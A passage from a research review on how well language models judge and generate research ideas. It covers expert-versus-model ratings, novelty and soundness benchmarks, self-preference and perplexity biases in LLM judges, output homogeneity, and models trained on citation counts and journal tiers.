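Before the work, the model's ideas scored significantly higher than people's on all four ratings. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, but not significantly (p = 0.175 to 0.586). So it is fairly clear that the model's lead disappeared, but not that people's ideas were better. When Si and colleagues counted each of the 181 reviews as a separate data point, people's ideas scored significantly higher on every rating except novelty. But several reviews of one project are not independent, so comparing ideas rather than reviews is safer.

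Most of the fall in ratings probably came from reviewers learning whether the method worked. Before the experiments, they often gave a proposal the benefit of the doubt. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". Afterwards they could judge the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that few had mentioned before.

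The fall in novelty ratings is harder to explain, because running an experiment doesn't change which papers already exist. Most of the reviewers were different the second time, but stricter reviewing alone can't explain the fall, since the novelty rating for people's ideas stayed at 4.9. Perhaps a finished paper makes it easier to see that a method with an impressive name is a small variation on a familiar one.

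Si and colleagues also checked whether a change in how the results were evaluated explained the larger drop. Six of the model's proposals called for people to evaluate the results, for instance native speakers of several languages, and the researchers used automatic evaluations instead to save time and money. This removed one of the proposals' attractions, but even without those six, ratings of the model's ideas fell significantly further than ratings of the human ideas.

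The people who worked on the model's ideas also spent less time on them, an average of 94 hours against 113. The shorter time might have lowered the quality of the projects, or the ideas might have offered less to work on. Reviewers gave both groups nearly the same scores for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea, so careless work is an unlikely explanation.

Experts' ratings before the work were also weak predictors of ratings after it. For the model's ideas, excitement ratings before and after had a moderate negative correlation, so the more exciting proposals tended to become the less exciting papers. Agreement with experts who have only read a proposal is therefore a low standard for a model judge.

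The study covers only prompting methods and ideas from a 2024 model. Newer models might do better, though there is some evidence that the weakness persists. In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which a later section covers, reviewers compared proposals from six newer models with published papers, and the proposals were furthest behind on expected success.

### Model judges and the novelty of questions

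If experts overrate new-sounding proposals, model judges may do so even more. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, tested this on research questions, which are easier to judge than full proposals because nobody has to assess a method. They used language models to identify the questions that 746 recent computer-science papers set out to answer. Six models then read the earlier work behind each paper and wrote five questions of their own. Two model judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored all the questions.

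For 50 cases, two experts compared the paper's question with the best of GPT-5.5's five, without knowing which was which. They judged only which was less obvious:

| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the paper's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts agreed with each other in 60% of cases, and with the model judges in only 22% to 40%. Given how often each expert chose each answer, the two experts would have agreed about 49% of the time by chance. Agreement between experts and models was within five points of the rate expected by chance. So the study gives strong evidence that the models and the experts favoured opposite sides overall, but little evidence that either expert's choice on a particular question was reliable.

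Two features of the design make the gap look larger. The judges' scores compare the best of five model questions with a single question from the paper, so even a judge that scored at random would often favour the model. The experts compared GPT-5.5's questions with ones that had already led to successful research, since a language model had inferred the papers' questions from finished papers among the 10% most cited in their subfields.

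In their comments, the experts called many of GPT-5.5's questions narrow, close to a small adjustment of one earlier paper, which helps to explain their choices. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked Gemini how closely each question stuck to a single source, it rated the models' questions as much narrower than the papers' (1.35 for GPT-5.5 against 0.47 for the papers, on a scale from 0 to 3). So Gemini could detect narrowness when asked about it, but its judgments of whether a question was obvious did not seem to reflect it.

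A measure of distance from earlier work would not have detected the narrowness either. In two embedding models, the papers' questions were closer to the earlier work than GPT-5.5's were, so the measure would have favoured GPT-5.5's questions, which the experts thought less original.

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) tests whether language models can pick the novel idea from a pair in which one was already accepted as novel and the other was written by a model. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the main test set, getting 21 pairs wrong. An expert who didn't know Claude's answers then compared 30 pairs, including those 21, and chose the accepted idea every time. This suggests that Claude's errors were real mistakes and not differences of opinion, although it is one person's view. Claude made far more errors when GPT-5.4 wrote the competing ideas, so a judge's accuracy on one model's ideas may not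 carry over to another's.

### Unsound proposals that models approve

A new idea can come with an experiment that can't test it. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the results from 1,099 ICLR submissions and asked 12 language models whether each research plan was sound. They labelled the plans by the conference reviewers' soundness scores, leaving out those on which reviewers disagreed or gave middling scores.

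On average, the models approved 92% of the sound proposals but also 74% of the unsound ones. When Ho and colleagues then told them to reject anything that was not clearly strong, the models approved 36% of the sound proposals and 20% of the unsound ones. The gap was 18 points with the first prompt and 16 with the second, so the stricter prompt made the models harsher without making them better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. GPT-5.4, the best judge under the first prompt, rejected every proposal under the second.

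A filter that approves nearly everything is of little use, and in one OMNI-EPIC run GPT-4o rejected only one task in 23. A system that looks up related papers also approved too much, accepting 66% of the unsound proposals it could assess, even with the better of the approval thresholds that Ho and colleagues describe.

The conference reviewers had seen the results and the models had not, so the models may have missed flaws that only the experiments revealed. To check this, 12 machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals without seeing the results, one researcher per proposal. The models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound.

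The paper doesn't report how well people do at the task, but its figures imply that the researchers' verdicts matched the conference reviewers' on about 80% of the 327 proposals. Under the first prompt, GPT-5.4 matched the reviewers on about 67%, and rejecting every proposal would have matched them on 64%. So a person can infer much of the reviewers' judgment from the plan alone, but the models inferred little of it.

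The models notice serious faults. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer tested the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It is worse at catching subtler flaws, which are presumably more common in the plans researchers submit.

### Choosing between safety proposals

A research system often has to choose between several reasonable projects. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this choice on proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart.

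Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most others scored close to chance. With only 92 pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the test can't rank the models reliably. The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is more likely to be real. Fable 5 reached 60% only at its highest reasoning setting and scored 48% at its lowest.

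Part of the models' trouble was that they often judged a proposal by how well it answered its question, although they and the researchers had been told not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its 60% overall comes from the same setup, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Models did 17 points better on those 18 pairs when Baig and colleagues removed the question. Some models also changed their answers considerably when the two proposals swapped places.

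### How much experts disagree

The estimate of 77% applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected for being clear-cut. Before the discussion, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time about which of two proposals was better, barely more than chance. They spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. Filtering out doubtful cases makes the test of models fairer, but it leaves out most of the choices a research system would face. Experts may have no shared view on those choices for a model to match.

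Reviewers of finished papers also disagree. In 2014, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS had two committees review the same 166 submissions, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. Committees accepting papers at random would have disagreed on about 35%. Cortes and Lawrence revisited the experiment in 2021 and estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores was subjective.

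Recordings of the discussions in the *TASTE* study show why researchers disagreed. Misreading by one researcher caused 17% of the disagreements, and one researcher's ignorance of earlier work caused 9%. Talking can fix both. Another 21% arose because researchers weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently. The largest share, 23%, came from different factual expectations, such as how well a technique would generalize, which often only an experiment can settle.

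## Familiarity and sameness in model judgments

Language models are trained on similar text in similar ways. If that training makes them favour the familiar, a panel of ten models could be as biased as one, because averaging their judgments doesn't remove a preference they all share.

Pretraining gives a reason to expect this. It teaches a model which sentences are likely but doesn't separately teach it which are good. When someone later asks the model to choose the better of two answers, it may fall back on likelihood. That is often a fair guide, because garbled answers are both unlikely and bad, but it can also count against original answers, which are unlikely too.

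Post-training could narrow the model's taste further, because engineers usually pool many raters' choices. Pooling favors an answer that nearly everyone finds acceptable over an odd one that a few people would love.

The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) describes two relevant biases. Token bias is a judge's tendency to favor words and word pieces that were frequent or prominent in pretraining, and the bandwagon effect is its tendency to favor majority opinion. A judge of research ideas would favor familiar ideas because of token bias and fashionable ones because of the bandwagon effect.

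### Perplexity

Researchers measure how predictable a text is to a model by its perplexity. The model reads the text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens:

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a model gives the two tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125. Their product is 0.0625, the square root of that is 0.25, and the perplexity is the inverse of the square root, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means the text was more predictable to the model.

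Perplexity depends on the model used to compute it, and it is usually very low for that model's own writing. It reflects wording as well as ideas, so a stale idea in eccentric prose can have a higher perplexity than a strange idea in smooth prose.

### Judges that favour their own text

Early evidence of self-preference was mixed. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that some judges favoured certain models more than people did, but these were not always the judges' own models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself.

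Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people had compared two models' answers. They had eight models judge the same pairs and looked at the pairs that included one of the judge's own answers:

self-preference = (how often the judge picks its own answer when people did) − (how often it picks the other answer when people did)

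GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other one. This gave it a score of 0.520, where a judge that agrees with people equally often in both situations scores 0.

Some of that gap may not come from self-preference. People had chosen GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs that the calculation covers, or 88%. A neutral judge that could tell GPT-4 was usually better, but found close cases hard, would also side with GPT-4 too often in the remaining 278. Three of the other models had negative scores, meaning they undervalued their own answers. That would make sense if the score partly depends on how good a model's answers are.

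The same paper's perplexity test is more informative. Wataoka and colleagues grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, then compared how often the judge and people chose each answer. Five of the six models they could test clearly favoured the more predictable answer, four of them more strongly than people did. For most of the models, the pattern was similar whether or not one of the answers was the judge's own. So a judge may favour its own text because that text is more predictable to it. GPT-4 couldn't be tested because its perplexities weren't available, but newer Llama models also followed perplexity more closely than people did.

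The test doesn't hold quality constant, though. Predictable answers may also be clearer, and people's preferences are only a rough control for that.

### Judges that favour their own family

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) builds on Wataoka's result and similar findings by Stureborg and colleagues (2024), but deals with quality more carefully. Each of four families of open models judged answers from all four, but no model judged its own text. The study used 194 prompts, six pairings of families, two orders and four judges, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

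The obvious way to look for bias is to ask whether a judge favours its own family over the others. By that method the Qwen judge looks heavily biased, because it gave Qwen's answers an average score of 0.62 and other families' answers 0.46, where 1 means always preferring an answer and 0 never. The Yi judge looks neutral, at 0.50 for both. But Qwen wrote the strongest answers in the panel's view and Yi the weakest, so the method mostly measures quality. Awuni and colleagues instead held the answers fixed and changed the judge:

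| Family that wrote the answers | Score from its own family's judge | Average score from the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 |

Every family got a higher score from its own judge, by 6.7 points on average (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). The Yi judge did favour Yi, but the weakness of Yi's answers had hidden this preference. A further check on quality took into account human verdicts on 266 pairs where two people agreed, and the family effect did not shrink.

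Familiarity seems to explain a good part of the family effect. The judges' average log-probability per token was −0.69 for text from their own family and −1.38 for text from other families, or perplexities of about 2 and 4. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their statistical model, the family effect fell by 61% but did not disappear. They do not call this relationship causal, since some third factor could make text from the same family both more predictable and more appealing.

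The bias is real but small compared with the judges' other faults. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, the judges named a different winner 55.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. The judges date from 2024, and stronger models may be more consistent.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) also suggests that perplexity only partly explains judges' preferences. When judges chose between answers in different languages, the correlation between their preferences and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. Even at the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to pick an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. If English dominates the judge's training text, this could also be a familiarity bias, but one that perplexity doesn't capture.

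All four studies test judging directly, but the judges choose the better answer rather than the more interesting idea. In a system like OMNI-EPIC, one model writes every proposal, so a judge's bias toward smooth model prose should favor them all about equally. The bias would matter more if unusual ideas read less smoothly, which is plausible because they need less common combinations of words. It would matter most when a model compares its own proposals with proposals written by people.

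### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known evidence of sameness is mainly about what models write. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to pick out questions with many reasonable answers from those real users had asked a chatbot. This left 26,070 open-ended questions, such as requests for a metaphor or a motto. They put 100 of these to more than 70 models, 25 of which the paper examines in detail. Each model answered every question 50 times, at settings that let the answers vary.

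They measured similarity with sentence embeddings, where a value near 1 means nearly identical text. Within a single model, the average similarity between answers to the same question was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced exactly the same nine-word motto for a self-help page. This is less surprising because they come from the same company, but DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, also shared several phrases in an advertisement for phone cases.

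Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 answers to each question and took the 50 that were most alike. On average, these came from about eight different models, whereas they would all have come from one if every model had its own distinctive answers.

Other researchers have studied whole populations of model-written ideas. In their review of this work, Zhong and colleagues report that Wenger and Kenett (2025) also found substantial similarity among ideas within and across models, and that several papers from 2026 relate the similarity to what the models know, the size of the group and crowding compared with human output. Most of these studies compare one model's ideas with another's, so they show that models repeat themselves but not whether people would have done the same.

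When a system uses one company's model to propose ideas and another's to judge them, both models may have learned similar habits. If so, the second may rate the first's clichés highly for the same reason the first wrote them. This is an inference, though, and a model that nearly always compares time to a river might still rate a fresher metaphor more highly when given one, just as a person can recognise a better joke than they could have thought of.

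### How similar is too similar

A similarity of 0.8 means little without something to compare it with. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues reported that answers to different questions usually have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. In a revised version of their paper, they acknowledge that this only shows the scale. Any two answers to the same question share a subject and much of their vocabulary, whoever writes them.

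Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, tried a stricter comparison, partly with Jiang and colleagues' own data. They compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them were above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61% above 0.8 for answers to the same question, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models do repeat ideas, but their share of pairs above 0.8 is two to three times that of the stricter comparison, a far smaller excess than the original reference point implies.

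They also re-examined the paper's most striking example, in which 25 models wrote metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to, which avoids embeddings. In new answers from 15 models, 80.5% mentioned a river and 13.6% a weaver. In the 43 models' answers that Jiang and colleagues shared, 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% anything to do with weaving.

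This corrects the description but hardly makes the models look more original. The better objection is that time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so the example overstates how narrow models are in general. The presence of eight models among the 50 most similar answers is also weaker evidence of sameness than it sounds, because there would have been about 22 if the models' answers had been completely interchangeable.

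The biggest gap is the lack of a human comparison. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and many people given the same prompt might well do so too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online for a small pilot, but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Without that comparison, the models' repeated use of the river metaphor could come from narrowing during training or accurately reflect what people write.

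Jiang and colleagues list training data, post-training, memorization and contamination by model-written text as possible causes, but leave the question open. Some evidence about post-training comes from a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues, cited by Schaeffer and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback made a model's outputs less diverse than supervised fine-tuning did.

People also like the familiar, which complicates the criticism of models for preferring it. In Wataoka and colleagues' test, the problem was that several model judges favored low-perplexity text more strongly than people did. The group leaders who rated SciMuse's ideas also preferred projects closer to their own field, though that may be because they knew what was worth doing there.

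### Judging where tastes differ

The second half of the Artificial Hivemind study tests judging. Jiang and colleagues had people rate 15 answers to each of 50 questions and compare ten pairs of answers per question. They collected 25 people's opinions on each answer and pair, far more than the usual three or so. The study then compared people's preferences with three kinds of model score: how predictable the answer was to each of 56 language models, the output of six reward models (which stand in for human raters during post-training), and the verdicts of four LLM judges.

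The table gives rank correlations with people's preferences between two answers. The last column covers only the 60% of pairs that people considered most alike in quality.

| Source of the score | All 500 pairs | Pairs closest in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity to Tulu 3 70B | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Perplexity to Qwen3 32B | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Tulu 3 8B reward model | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, asked for overall quality | 0.24 | 0.18 |

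Every score did worse on pairs of similar quality, and Jiang and colleagues found a similar drop on items where people disagreed most. They suspect this happens because models train mostly on examples with a clear winner. A system choosing between research ideas would often face similarly hard choices, because the weak candidates would already be gone.

Some of the drop would happen with any judge. If two answers are about equally good, the average preference between them is close to zero and depends heavily on which 25 people took part, which leaves less for a model to predict. With so many raters, one could estimate a human agreement ceiling for each subset, which would show how much of the drop is due to the models.

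Perplexity tracked people's preferences better than GPT-4o's explicit verdicts did. The correlations for the 56 language models ranged from 0.31 to 0.46. A text's predictability carries information about which answer people prefer, so a judge that ignored it might agree with people less.

Jiang and colleagues found that when people were divided over several answers, their average ratings were often about equal, but reward models still scored the answers differently. A model trained on these scores will drift towards one answer, even though people as a group liked the others just as much.

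### Widening the choices

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor request on 15 models and 12 subjects. In one, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something else. All five generally increased the spread of the answers in embedding space, and the poet prompt more than tripled one measure of it, from 13.8 to 44.8.

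The gain in the variety of ideas was much less certain. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers that a language model could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. But the share of all answers that the model could not classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. The effective number of ideas, which counts rare ideas for less than common ones, rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Some of the new variety may therefore be vagueness or unusual vocabulary. Similarly, when Earle and colleagues gave models different personalities, their collection of pictures filled with nondescript noise.

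These experiments changed what models wrote. None of them included a judge prompted to adjust for familiarity, so they don't show whether a prompt can correct a judge.

The usual remedy for judges is to pool several models. Mishra and colleagues found that a pool matched the spread of people's ratings of mathematics problems more closely than a single model did. Pooling should also reduce the family effect, because in a panel with one judge from each of four families, only one judge favors each family's text. Awuni and colleagues found that the choice of judges changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with such a balanced panel. But if an idea is unfamiliar to all four judges, they may all mark it down, and their agreement will make the low score look more trustworthy.

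Wataoka and colleagues suggest giving a judge less weight on texts that are very predictable to it. This would reduce favouritism between models. But a text may be predictable to a judge because the judge is well trained on the subject, so the rule would sometimes give the most weight to the judges least able to interpret the text.

The other option is to show the model what already exists. In Zhong and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's idea diversity in machine-learning systems was 17% with no guidance. It was 53% when the model had an assigned topic and could read other agents' earlier proposals, compared with 85% for human papers. The assigned topic may account for much of that gain.

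An archive could also work against a judge that relies on likelihood. Once a prompt contains 50 bridge-crossing tasks, another becomes easier to predict, so the judge would tend to favour repeats even when instructed to reject them. OMNI's experiments suggest that instructions can overcome this tendency when the repetition is obvious, since GPT-3 reliably labelled repeated tasks as boring. Instructions may fail when the repetition is subtle, as with an old research method under a new name, because the novelty checks passed some well-known methods as new.

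## Models trained to predict which research will be cited or accepted

Prompts, panels and archives all rely on the taste a model already has. Further training might add to it, but that requires many examples of good judgment, and expert ratings are slow to collect. Citations and journal acceptances, though, are two large public records of what researchers valued. In March 2026, two teams reported training language models on these records, one team on each.

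According to the short history in *MIRAI* (2026), researchers have tried to forecast papers' impact for well over a decade, at first from hand-picked features and later from embeddings of the text. More recently, researchers have used such forecasters to judge ideas in general, and then as a reward for models that write ideas.

### Learning from citation counts

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define scientific taste in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and they measure impact by citations. They compare this to David Hume's view that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges.

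Raw citation counts would make poor labels, because older papers have had longer to collect citations and some fields cite more than others. Tong and colleagues therefore paired papers from the same narrow subject category and about the same date, drawn from 2.1 million preprints posted up to the end of 2024. They kept a pair only if it met two conditions:

higher count − lower count ≥ 8

(higher count − lower count) / higher count ≥ 0.3

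A pair with 20 and 12 citations passes both filters, but a pair with 100 and 92 fails the second because the gap is only 8% of the higher count. The filters left 720,341 pairs, 83% from physics and 10% from computer science.

The trained model is called Scientific Judge. It reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out some reasoning and names the paper it expects to have more citations. For each pair it writes eight such answers, and each correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The training algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

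advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

If six of the eight answers are right, the right ones get an advantage of about 0.6 and the wrong ones about −1.7. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right, the model learns nothing from that pair.

The citation gaps are larger in the test pairs than in the training pairs. In the main test, the more cited paper has at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. The scoring is strict, though, because Tong and colleagues show the model each pair in both orders and count the answer as correct only if it picks the right paper both times. Guessing independently each time would score about 25%, and always choosing the first paper would score 0%.

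### What the models could do without training

The smallest model in the study, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 5.3% before training and 61.9% after. Much of this gain must have come from learning to ignore the order of the papers, because a score so far below 25% means that the untrained model was mostly choosing by position.

Larger models could already do much of this without citation training. Training raised the score of Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without it, beating the trained Qwen model in computer science (87.5% against 83.5%) but doing worse in mathematics and physics. With 1,000 test pairs, the overall gap of 1.1 points could easily be chance. Training let a much smaller model catch up with a leading one, but it isn't clear how much a leading model would gain from the same training.

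Some of these scores could reflect memory. The main test uses papers from the years covered by the training data, and a large model may have read about the famous ones. Tong and colleagues checked this with papers from 2025, including some posted after the release of the Qwen3 models:

| Test of Qwen3-30B | Pairs | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
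| Papers from September to December 2025 | 194 | 69.6% | 81.4% |
| Biology preprints from another website | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Reviewers' scores at the ICLR conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The judge can't have seen the papers from late 2025 in pretraining, so its gain on them must come from learning something that carries over to new papers. The study does not report GPT-5.4's score on the 2025 papers, which would have shown how much of its 81.6% came from memory. The gain in biology is nine pairs, too few to mean much.

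The ICLR result looks like the strongest evidence that the judge learned more than citation habits, since reviewers score a submission before it has had much time to collect citations. But Tong and colleagues kept only the top and bottom 10% of submissions each year, and the typical pair differed by 6.1 points on a scale of 1 to 10, which makes the task much easier than ranking the submissions in between.

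They also trained versions on computer science pairs alone and tested them on other fields. Qwen3-30B improved in physics from 64.4% to 70.9%. An older model, Qwen2.5-32B, did about as well after training on computer science alone as after training on every field (81.8% against 81.5%). For that model, at least, what it learned was not specific to a field. It may have learned a general sense of importance, but it may also have learned that some kinds of paper, such as surveys and widely used datasets, attract citations in every field without necessarily containing a new idea.

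### Using the judge as a reward

Tong and colleagues then used the judge to train Scientific Thinker, a model that proposes research ideas. Its starting points are 4,000 highly cited papers from the first seven months of 2025. The model reads a paper's title and abstract and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up project. For each paper it writes a group of ideas, and a 4-billion-parameter version of Scientific Judge compares every idea with every other:

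reward = comparisons won / (ideas in the group − 1)

A group of eight ideas has 28 pairs to compare, and an idea that wins five of its seven comparisons gets a reward of 0.71. Tong and colleagues compare ideas in pairs because there is no agreed scale for scoring one idea by itself.

They tested the result by having the trained and untrained models each propose an idea starting from the same paper. The larger trained model's idea won 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% when the starting papers were from later months than the training papers. The smaller trained model's idea won 76.5% and 76.0% of the time, respectively.

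Three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, judged these contests by majority vote, and no scientist judged any of them. The prompt asked the models which paper would have the higher citation count, and the same prompt was used to compute the reward during training. Using different models as final judges guards against ideas that exploit a quirk of the small reward model, but not against a bias that all four models share, so the result is still vulnerable to Goodhart's law.

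The best evidence on this point comes from Tong and colleagues, who also trained Scientific Thinker with an untrained Qwen3-4B as the reward model to see how much the citation training contributed. The larger Thinker's ideas then won 73.0% of contests, compared with 81.5% for the version rewarded by Scientific Judge. A 50% win rate would mean no improvement, so the untrained judge produced 23 of the 31.5 points of gain. On the later papers, it produced 20.5 of 33. Most of the improvement therefore came from optimizing for the opinion of a language model without citation training. The ideas may have improved, but they may also have moved towards the kind of abstract that language models rate highly.

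Tong and colleagues defend the panel by noting that it picks the more cited of two published papers 84.4% of the time. But accuracy on published papers may not carry over to text written by models, and in Mishra and colleagues' study it did not. In Si and colleagues' study, the model's ideas lost their lead once people carried them out. Tong and colleagues accept that, without experiments, their evaluation may not reflect the ideas' real potential, and they suggest carrying out some of them.

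In another comparison, the larger Scientific Thinker won 61.0% of its contests against GPT-5.2, 58.5% against GLM-5 and 43.0% against Gemini 3 Pro. Those three models were also the judges, so the comparison may be slightly unfair to Scientific Thinker if they favored their own ideas.

Fan and colleagues, a separate team, ran the one test of Scientific Judge against individual scientists. They used it and other judges as starting points for predicting the choices of the quantum-algorithm researchers in their study. Starting from Scientific Judge gave a score of 0.644, compared with 0.583 for a general-purpose judge, 0.667 for a judge that scores research proposals against a rubric, and 0.693 for their own method. Citation training seems to help a little, but the test was so small that these gaps amount to only a few predictions each.

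### Learning from journals

Citations take years to accumulate. They also depend on the venue's prestige and the authors' connections, and reviewers can't see them when deciding whether an idea is worth pursuing. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) raise these objections to Tong's approach in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, and use the journal's decision to publish instead of citations.

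They covered eight fields: psychology, economics, communication, sociology, political science, management, business and finance, and public administration. For each field, experts sorted journals into four tiers, labelled exceptional, strong, fair, and limited. In management, the study's own authors did most of this sorting. Each article received its journal's tier.

A language model turned every article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words that gave the research question and its theoretical background but left out the results, authors and journal. Judging these pitches is closer to judging an idea than Tong and colleagues' task, because the abstract of a finished paper usually reports the results.

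The training is also simpler. It adjusts the model to give the correct label a higher probability after reading a pitch, with no written reasoning. Each field had about 2,100 to 5,600 training examples. The test pitches came from articles published after June 2025, 120 in management and 200 in each of the other fields. Each tier had the same number of pitches, so guessing would score 25%.

In every field, the untrained models scored close to that. Averaged over the eight fields, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 34.3% of the time and GPT-5.5 30.9%. The best trained model in each field scored from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. In management, the authors could also recruit people to do the same task, among them 48 journal editors and editorial board members:

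| Judge of the 120 management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Average of 11 leading untrained models | 31.1% |
| Best of the 11 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% |
| Editors, individually | 36.2% |
| Editors, majority vote | 41.6% |
| 174 junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Best trained model (Qwen3-4B) | 59.2% |

The majority votes leave out ties, which for the editors removed 31 of the 120 pitches. Junior researchers matched the editors only because many more of them judged each pitch. With panels of the same size, their majority vote fell to about 36%.

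### Why the untrained models did so badly

A second test suggests a milder conclusion than these scores, which seem to show that untrained models have almost no taste in social science and editors not much more. Gong and colleagues had models choose the better management pitch in each of 300 pairs, where guessing would be right half the time. Untrained GPT-4.1 was right 76.0% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.3% and GPT-5.2 78.7%. After training on tiers, GPT-4.1 scored 84.3%.

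The untrained models could usually rank two pitches but could not reliably place a pitch on its own in the right tier, partly because they rated pitches too highly. Six of the 11 models never used the label "limited", although a quarter of the pitches deserved it, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in one tier. Training on labelled examples shows a model how often to use each label, and the prompt evidently did not. Training raised GPT-4.1's score by about 30 points on the tier test and 8 on the paired test. The gain on the paired test is probably a better guide to how much the training improved the model's taste.

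The editors may have had the same difficulty. They hardly agreed on exact tiers, with a kappa of 0.047, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed moderately on which pitches were better or worse (0.307 on a measure that accounts for tier order). Gong and colleagues report paired comparisons only for models, so the claim that a small trained model beats experts is based on the task that suits the experts least.

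The trained models' confidence predicted whether they were right, while the editors' confidence did not. A paired test would not remove this advantage. On the 10% of pitches where the models were most confident, they were right 94.6% of the time on average. Gong and colleagues propose using the models for clear cases and leaving uncertain ones to people.

They also tried reinforcement learning with written reasoning, much as Tong and colleagues did, and reached only 40.3% in management. They suggest that taste is hard to put into words, so a model learns it better from examples than by reasoning. That may be right, but reinforcement learning worked well for Tong and colleagues, who had far more data and an easier question with only two possible answers.

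### SciTaste-Bench and the effect of tools

A third project, *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), tests models without training them. It uses 300 articles published between 1996 and 2023, 50 each from physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology, medicine and finance. Ten language models scored each article from 0 to 100, both overall and on seven qualities.

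No experts supplied the correct answers. A formula calculates them from data about each article:

| Quality | Weight | Calculated from |
|---|---|---|
| Citation dynamics | 29.5% | Number of citations |
| Journal impact | 15.3% | Impact factor and journal rankings |
| Conceptual innovation | 12.9% | Concepts and topics the article covers |
| Knowledge breadth | 11.8% | Number, age and variety of references |
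| Semantic novelty | 11.6% | Distance from similar papers, among other measures |
| Team collaboration | 10.1% | Number of authors and countries |
| Disruptiveness | 8.9% | Whether later papers cite it in place of its sources |

Gao and colleagues set the weights by how well each quality predicted citations and journal impact in 998 quantum physics papers, then applied them to all six fields. They call this a main limitation. Their measure of impact also gives an article more points for having more authors in more countries, which doesn't seem like a sign of taste.

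To score the models, they compared each model's overall scores with the formula's:

relative error = sum of |model's score − formula's score| / sum of the formula's scores

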